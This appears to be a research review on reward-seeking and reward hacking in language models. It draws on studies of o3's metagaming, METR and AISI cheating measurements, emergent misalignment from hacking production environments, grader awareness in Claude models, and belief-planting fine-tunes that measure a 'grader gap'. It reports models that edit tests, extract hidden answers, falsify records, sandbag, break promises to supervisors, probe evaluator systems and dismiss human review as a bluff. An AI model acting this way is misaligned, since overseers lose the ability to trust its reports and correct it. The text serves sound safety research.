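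This ceiling applies to what o3 earned, not to what a more skilful model could have earned on the same tasks. D also counts the opportunities to mislead that o3 missed, which may have been most of them. Lyu and colleagues' small model never picked up tricks that its grader would have accepted, because it hardly ever tried them. The low hacking rate is therefore compatible with a large reward advantage that o3 did not find during this stretch of training.

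Metagaming may have spread because thinking about the grader improves honest work. A model that reasons about what hidden tests might check may handle cases it would otherwise have missed, such as an empty file or a leap year, and earn more reward because its code is better. An honest model could do the same, so this gain would not count towards D.

Metagaming could also become more common without raising reward itself, because it accompanies reasoning that does. For example, training might strengthen a habit of rereading the requirements and listing the ways an answer could fail, and that list might include remarks about graders. The treatment-plant result is evidence against only the simplest version of this explanation, in which longer reasoning contains more of everything.

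A third possibility is that exploits earned reward and nobody noticed. The researchers could count only the hacks they detected. One of them believes it is now standard practice to have language models grade against rubrics that models also write. An overconfident summary that pleases such a grader would probably not be recognized as a hack, and neither would flattery like GPT-4o's.

Training records could help separate these explanations. Developers could take several answers to the same prompt, compare those that mention graders with those that don't, and regrade them all with a careful audit. They could also delete the remarks about graders from half-finished reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether its score changes.

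| Explanation | Extra reward of answers that mention graders, after the audit | Effect of deleting the remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about graders improves honest work | Remains | Reward and true quality both fall |
| Metagaming accompanies other useful reasoning | Remains | No change |
| Exploits went undetected | Shrinks or disappears | Reward falls, true quality does not |

The tenfold increase in reasoning about graders need not mean that such reasoning earned much extra reward, because even a tiny advantage could have produced it. On the earlier benchmark for a plain policy gradient, an advantage of 0.2 takes a strategy from 1% to 50% in 100 updates. A rise from 2% to 20.6% requires an advantage of only about 0.009 over 1,000 updates, or about 0.0009 over 10,000. These are not estimates for o3, since the benchmark is invented and the 2% and 20.6% figures come from tests outside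 training.

### Scores with cheating counted as success and as failure

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, has published results for the same model with cheating counted as failure and as success. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR normally counts a cheat as a failure, even if it passed the task's own checks.

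| Model | Cheats count as failures | Cheats count as successes | METR drops cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | About 2 h 45 min | About 3 h 48 min | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h (95% interval 5 to 40) | Over 270 h | 71 h (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |

METR ran an automated monitor over 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. The monitor flagged 27, and staff who read those confirmed 14 as real hacks. A grader that accepted all 14 would give roughly 14/385, or 0.036, more reward per attempt on average than one that rejected them.

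The reward advantage must be smaller than that, because honest attempts would have succeeded on some of the same tasks. If they would have succeeded half the time, the hacks added 0.018. That is still more than twice the top of the earlier range for flattery on prompts with a mistaken belief (−0.002 to 0.008).

The gain was larger on long tasks. METR put the model's 80% time horizon at about 30 minutes, which indicates how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At that rate of decline, counting hacks as successes raises the pass rate on a task of 2 hours 45 minutes from 50% to about 57%.

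How cheating is counted affects the measured performance of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, more than anything else. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If success fell with task length as steeply as it did for Codex-Max, counting the cheats as successes would raise Sol's pass rate on an 11.3-hour task from 50% to at least 93%. This figure is very rough. METR does not consider any of Sol's three time horizons a robust measurement, and the 270-hour estimate is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure.

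Neither way of scoring shows how Sol would have done on those tasks if it had not cheated. Dropping the cheating runs comes closer, but it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year. A better test would be to close the loopholes, rerun the same model on the same tasks, and compare the new scores with the old ones.

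The same hacks can also lower a model's reward if the grader is strict enough. METR's monitor caught 95% of known hacks from other models. Suppose a training grader caught the same share, and gave no reward for hacks it caught and full reward for those it missed. A hack would then earn 5% of the full reward on average, so it would earn more than an honest attempt only on tasks where the honest attempt had less than a 5% chance of success.

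Both sets of results come from finished models on METR's tasks, not from training. METR also believes the wording of its prompts affects how often models cheat. It says it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### How often models try to cheat

Attempts to cheat are common even when they earn nothing. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string while staying within a stated scope. Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a machine outside the task. According to The Decoder, the rates over 475 runs per model ranged from 7.8%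 for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%.

AISI calls these rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand and, as far as it knows, has never published a result inflated by successful cheating. If every detected attempt had succeeded on a task the model would otherwise have failed, cheating would have added between 0.08 and 0.14 to the average score. The figure under a less strict grader would be lower, since many attempts would still fail and the model might have succeeded without cheating in some of those runs.

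More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the rate depends substantially on how each developer trained its model, including any alignment training. Developers may have worked harder to suppress cheating in their stronger models, so the lack of a trend is weak evidence about whether the reward advantage grows with ability.

In one case, AISI accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Honest attempts at an impossible task always fail, so cheating would earn more reward on average even if it rarely worked. Broken tasks in a training set could therefore reward this kind of persistence. Similarly, cheating returned sooner in Wu and Tang's experiment when honest success was scarce.

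### Hacks in Anthropic's production environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) showed that a developer's real training tasks can reward cheating enough for it to spread. They taught a pretrained model about known hacks, through synthetic documents or instructions in the prompt, and then trained it on a selection of coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to hack those environments.

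The model also began to misbehave where no hack was available. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned the hacks but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

The researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks and chose environments where the hacks would work, so the experiment does not estimate how often such environments occur or how soon an untaught model would find the hacks. It does show that the conflict between reward and intention exists in real training tasks, whereas Bottman and Oblomkov had to build it into theirs.

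The wider misbehaviour is separate from reward-seeking. Sabotaging a codebase earns no reward, so a model that wanted only a high score would have no reason to do it. Unlike the models MacDiarmid and colleagues studied, the o3 checkpoints gave no misaligned answers when Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on them, although they often reasoned about reward. The lack of misaligned answers may be due to their low rate of successful hacking.

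### Grader awareness inside Claude models

Anthropic has looked for awareness of graders in its models' internal activity as well as in their written reasoning. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which covers pre-release tests, describes the model's tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded, which appeared to have modest effects on its behaviour. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware of being graded, even where neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading.

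The share was larger in some coding tasks for the next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards, reports that grader awareness increased during training and varied between groups of coding environments. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card, puts it at about 24% of training episodes in the environments where the risk of grader hacking was greatest, with about 6% actively exploitative. In real use the share fell to about 3%.

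Anthropic also suppressed the internal signs of grader awareness, which changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments. According to Digital Applied, grader awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as its hedges and assurances that it had done as the user asked, but not the code itself. Because this was an intervention, it is stronger evidence that grader awareness influences behaviour than a count of remarks about graders would be.

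It also suggests that the reward at stake was modest. If 6% of all episodes in these environments were exploitative, and presentation earned as much from the grader as misleading answers earn from human raters (a gain of 0.06 to 0.24), the average gain would be about 0.004 to 0.014 in those environments and less across all of training. Anthropic's graders may respond to presentation quite differently from people, so this estimate is useful only as an order of magnitude.

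The drop in reasoning about graders during real use has at least two possible explanations. The model might be a reward-seeker, which would think less about graders where it saw no sign of one. Or training might have given the model a habit tied to a certain type of coding prompt, and that habit would also appear less often among ordinary requests.

Models misjudge these situations fairly often, which adds to the cost, c, of acting on such judgements. When AISI asked Opus 4.8 to tell real usage data from synthetic recreations of the same tasks, it was right 79% of the time, up from 68% for its predecessor.

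Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them, which weakens the explanation that it misunderstood the rules. But those actions served a goal the user had set, so they are evidence of knowing misconduct, not of a wish for reward.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

A model's written reasons may not explain its choice. Suppose a model in training must choose between the answer it believes is right and the one its grader seems to expect. It writes that giving the expected answer would prevent training from making it less honest. It then appears to dismiss this thought, but gives the expected answer anyway.

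Taken at face value, the model's reasoning is training-gaming to keep a value the developers want, though the same reasoning could also protect a bad value. But the model seems to reject the argument and then act in line with it, so we can't tell from its words why it chose as it did. It may just have learned to give expected answers.

Written reasoning can also mislead by leaving out what drives an action. AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

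OpenAI's later training of o3 shows that changes in such reasoning are hard to interpret. The table compares the last checkpoint from capabilities training with the model OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying the treatment plant's records | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Scoring badly on purpose to avoid losing deployment | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
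| Reporting success on an impossible coding task | 62.1% to 58.3% | Not given |

In the treatment-plant test, o3 may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have kept reasoning about graders and stopped writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In released products, they confirmed metagaming in roughly 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, but these rates aren't comparable because they come from different models.

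In replies to readers, they are cautious about motives. One of them wrote that o3's reasoning wandered so much that it fitted several incompatible explanations of the model's behavior. In the treatment-plant test, the model sometimes claimed to remember a similar task on which honesty had reduced its reward, and lied for that reason. In the quiz, it sometimes decided to score badly to show its cunning, but experiments did not clearly show that this reasoning caused the choice.

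A critic objected to the category itself, arguing that any capable model has to work out where its prompt came from, and that no clear line separates the "story" of a task from the people who wrote it. The critic also thought that the faults people meet in everyday use looked more like reflexes left over from training than a flexible pursuit of reward, since they persist when the user plainly dislikes them. The researcher agreed that the definition needed work but said that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants.

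### The missing comparison run

The o3 study follows one run in detail and has no comparison run in which only the graders differ. As a model trains, it becomes more capable, sees more tasks, and may learn more about how such tasks work. Any of these changes could increase metagaming even if exploiting graders earned no reward.

A direct comparison would start two runs from the same checkpoint on the same tasks, one with the original graders and one with graders that developers had repaired as thoroughly as they could. If metagaming rose equally in both, exploitable reward would not be the cause. If it rose more with the original graders, the difference in true performance would show how much of the extra reward came from misleading the graders. Each version would need several runs, because Bottman and Oblomkov's nearly identical runs ended up far apart. Training for a few hundred steps from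 a late checkpoint would take much less compute than repeating a frontier run.

Comparison runs would also reduce the problems with automated measurement. Only about half of the runs that METR's monitor flagged were hacks, so a rate based on flags alone would have been nearly double the true one. Such an error matters little in a comparison if it affects both sides equally, but it matters more within a single run, because the model's vocabulary changes during training. Late in o3's training, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to graders and monitors, and the researchers found them only by extensive reading. A monitor would understate the increase if it missed those words and overstate it if it treated every "scoreboard" as a grader.

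Researchers outside the labs cannot repeat a frontier run, but they can change what a trained checkpoint believes about its grader without altering the checkpoint itself. Højmark and colleagues did this with checkpoints from o3's training.

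## Tests of whether models follow what they believe the grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model acts differently when its beliefs about the grader change. It should if it seeks reward, but not if it acts out of habit. This test is a better guide to a model's motives than what the model writes about its grader. On tasks designed to tempt a model into pleasing its grader, an early and a late o3 checkpoint both wrote about what the grader wanted in 30–32% of their answers. Both took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they must have taken some of those actions without writing about what the grader wanted.

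### The trouble with stating the grader's wishes in the prompt

The easiest way to change a model's beliefs about its grader is to describe the grader in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this with short Python problems. They told the model that the grader preferred one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They then swapped the preferences and measured how much the model's style changed to follow the grader's preference.

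Both o3 checkpoints sided with the grader, but neither did so consistently more than the other. When the preferences were in the user's message, the early checkpoint shifted 56 percentage points towards the grader and away from users, and the late one shifted 69. When the grader was set against OpenAI's leadership instead of users, the shifts were 50 and 48 points. When the preferences were in the developer's or system's instructions, the early checkpoint shifted more.

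This is probably because a capable model can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one answer, the late checkpoint worked out that the grader wanted double quotes, guessed that the test might be checking whether it would defy the grader, and used single quotes. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, was even more sensitive to the wording. Adding a one-line tag that hinted at a hidden task changed its shifts from 19 and 40 points towards what the grader wanted to 9 and 5 points away from it.

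### How the grader gap works

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as academic papers, news articles and company memos, written as if false claims were true. The documents described what the grader and one other authority preferred, with about 4,600 documents for each. The documents did not describe AI models acting on those preferences, because a model trained on them might then have imitated that behavior.

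One pair of styles was list comprehensions and for-loops. A comprehension builds a list in a single line of Python, while a loop adds the items one at a time. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. The second copy's documents reverse both preferences. In their summary for OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers define the result as

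grader gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

where R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. Suppose the first copy uses them in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is then 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. A gap of zero could mean that the model gave both parties equal weight or that it ignored them both.

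The documents describe a second authority to stop a belief about one party from spreading to another. In early experiments, they described only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and started using comprehensions. Likewise, a model that tries to help its users might assume that they like whatever the grader rewards, unless the documents give users the opposite preference.

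The researchers usually report the gap in log-odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't fall or rise much further. A one-unit increase in log-odds raises a rate from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%.

### Checks on models with known tendencies

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model did, so the measurement had moved in the right direction.

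A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. It raised the gap for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had also found that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly. Kimi's gap may be smaller partly because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership.

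Editing tests is a narrow trick that the documents never mentioned, and learning it alone shouldn't change how a model builds lists. The larger gaps therefore suggest that rewarding the trick also strengthened a broader tendency to do what graders reward. However, the experiment compared the trained models with unmodified ones, so it can't rule out that training on the same tasks with tests that nobody could edit would also have widened the gap.

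### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run in which metagaming had increased, all from before safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the model sided with the grader more at later checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional European law. The gaps between pairs of these three authorities stayed near zero and changed comparatively little. The rise was clear against all three on ordinary short problems, but on coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

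A larger gap could mean that the grader's influence had grown or that the other authority's had shrunk. Suppose a belief about the grader moves the log-odds of using comprehensions by u, and a belief about users moves them by v. The beliefs pull in opposite directions, and the second copy reverses both, so the gap is 2(u − v). If training had reduced the influence of users, leadership and European law by the same amount, all three grader gaps would have grown while the gaps between the other authorities stayed the same. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because European law had little relevance to these tasks and so its influence had little room to fall.

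For each pairing, the researchers estimated a probability of over 99.9% that the average grader gap rose. This figure accounts only for the uncertainty from testing a limited number of answers. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned model. In a check on a smaller model, five repeats of one fine-tune gave rates that varied by four to six points, even though the repeats shared most of their documents. More importantly, all four checkpoints come from one training run.

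### When honesty depends on the grader

Coding style has no moral content, so Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps the two. In the test, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a coding task, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it.

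| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap between the two beliefs was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

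The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of these documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion changed little, perhaps because they matched what it had learned to expect in training. The belief that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect. A reward-seeker can be honest nearly all the time if it thinks honesty earns reward, so a good score on an honesty test doesn't show that the model would stay honest under a different grader.

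### Other explanations for the rising gap

Later checkpoints might be better at remembering the documents. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked directly, but the later ones brought up the documents more often while working. On the ten added sets of tasks, among the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning, the early checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims in about 1% of its answers and the late checkpoint in about 11%.

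Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the grader gap still rose. However, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, which weakens the test because those few answers may not be typical of the rest.

Recall may also be part of what the test is meant to measure. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please OpenAI's leadership recalled the leadership's preference almost perfectly, but named the European law's preference correctly only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the European documents alone, it answered that question correctly every time. So it could learn the fact, but usually failed to report it when a favoured authority wanted the opposite. If o3's later checkpoints thought of the grader more often because they had come to care about it,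 controlling for recall would also remove some of the reward-seeking from the measurement.

Alternatively, later checkpoints may have found it easier to believe that graders care about quotation marks than that executives do. When asked to rate the documents' realism, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores than the early one, but the drop was about the same for every authority. The researchers consider this weak evidence against the explanation, since a model's rating of a document may not match how deeply training on it changes the model's beliefs.

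The model might also associate graders with programming more readily as it gets better at programming. A good test would set the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code. Højmark and colleagues propose this test but have not run it. They do find rising gaps on tasks that place the code inside other situations, such as deciding whether to disable an oversight monitor.

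Some of the association with graders probably comes from pretraining. Text about schools, software testing and machine learning often links a task to someone or something that scores it, so a coding prompt could make a model think of a grader before reinforcement learning starts. Training would then strengthen the association wherever thinking about tests led to better code. This could explain why only the grader's influence grew, even if the model had no early motive to seek reward. It fits the broken promises less well, unless a habit that began as a way to write better code later overrode other commitments. Measuring the gap before reinforcement learning and after training with sound tests would help separate these possibilities.

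### A toy test with reward hints

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment on the same training run, which also found that the model had shifted towards doing what it believed the grader rewarded. Researchers asked the model for a number and hinted that reward depended on giving an odd one, which contradicted the instructions. The gaming rate is how often the model followed the hint.

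The late checkpoint gamed more than the early one across different wordings of the instructions. It ignored the hint field when the researchers labelled it as a cost or a loss. During training, the model increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade". It also decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, by reasoning alone.

Warnings reduced the gaming but didn't stop it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the researchers told it that doing so was misaligned and unwanted. It also did so when told that its answer would almost certainly be checked, or that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed. In some cases it concluded that the threat of human review was a bluff. A careful reward-seeker could have concluded the same, because the researchers did not tell the model that a failed check would lower its reward.

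The conflict here is written in the prompt, so the model may be responding to what it thinks the test is about. Højmark and colleagues used a similar number task as one of five extra prompt-based tests. The early checkpoint had higher rates in two of the five, the late checkpoint had higher rates in two, and they tied in one. The toy environment is therefore stronger evidence that the late checkpoint could put a reward hint above an instruction than that this tendency had grown since the early checkpoint.

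The released version of o3, which had received safety training, gamed less than the late checkpoint. Commenters disagreed about why. One thought that safety training had mostly taught o3 to avoid such hacks for the right reasons. OpenAI probably hadn't trained o3 on puzzles like this one, the commenter argued, so o3 was unlikely to have just become better at hiding its reward hacking.

One of the researchers replied that o3 had partly learned to recognise tests designed to catch it, and that it still hacked rewards in real use. When o3 declined to follow the hint, it often reasoned at length about whether this was an alignment test, but the researcher had not yet tested whether that reasoning caused the lower gaming rate in this environment.

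They also disagreed about what the gaming revealed. The commenter argued that a schemer, which seeks reward to gain power later, would avoid such an obvious hack because getting caught could lead developers to retrain it. The researcher doubted that developers would respond to a toy result with retraining that could remove a hidden goal, so a schemer might risk little by gaming. Højmark and colleagues' test can't settle this, because a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else would both follow the grader.

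The test could help with the first disagreement. If safety training had weakened o3's reward-seeking, the released model should have a smaller grader gap than the late checkpoint. If the training had mainly taught o3 that graders punish this kind of hack, new documents about what graders reward should still change its behaviour a great deal.

### From trained exploits to new ones

In an earlier experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately turned a set of rewarded habits into a general policy. They wanted a model with a known hidden aim that other teams could try to uncover. They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional errors in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to answers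 that don't recommend seeing a doctor.

Learning about the errors did not by itself make the model exploit them more often. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those errors. They held back the other five and removed imitation examples in which any of the five could have applied.

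The model began to exploit the held-back errors too, although training had never rewarded it for that. It also exploited errors that it first read about in a prompt. In one case, the prompt contained several news articles, including one claiming that reward models score code blocks highly. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a pointless code block. It exploited such errors more often than it catered to similar quirks of other parties, so it wasn't just following any preference it had read about.

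The training must have strengthened something that the exploits had in common, because 47 separate habits would not produce this behaviour. Learning only to add chocolate to recipes, for example, would not lead a model to start using code blocks. This fits the idea that a strategy gains from every task to which it transfers.

However, the conditions made a general policy unusually easy to learn. The documents gave the model a single explanation for dozens of otherwise unrelated oddities, and doing whatever reward models score highly is simpler than learning each oddity separately. The imitation stage also supplied examples of exploitation, so the model did not have to discover them by chance. Ordinary training on human ratings does not include a list of the raters' errors. Marks and colleagues show that rewarded habits can become a general policy, but not how often they do so without such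 documents and examples.

### What a growing gap leaves open

The rising grader gap is good evidence that o3's training favoured reward-seeking, or something closely tied to it. Like the rise in metagaming, the gap does not show how much extra reward the tendency earned, because even a small advantage could have produced the gap over enough updates.

The gap also can't be used in the earlier formulas for training time, because it measures how the model chose when false documents had created a conflict between the grader and someone else, not the share of training episodes in which the model sought reward. Real training may contain far fewer such conflicts.

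Højmark and colleagues cite one result that more directly connects attention to the grader with reward. When Anthropic suppressed grader awareness in its Claude model, the model earned less reward in training environments. Some of that loss could come from honest work that no longer met the grader's requirements, so it doesn't measure the reward advantage of training-gaming.

It is also uncertain whether human ratings would have the same effect. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested and chose programming partly because unit tests give clear clues about what earns reward. They note that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most aware of reward in conversation. Human raters would give noisier scores and fewer explicit clues than unit tests, so more of the reward could depend on the model's habits.

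To apply the test to such a model, developers would need documents that separate what raters score highly from what users want, even though the same person often fills both roles. They could then compare checkpoints from two runs, one trained on ordinary ratings and one on ratings that experts had carefully corrected. If the gap grew much more in the run with ordinary ratings, errors in human judgement would probably be the cause.
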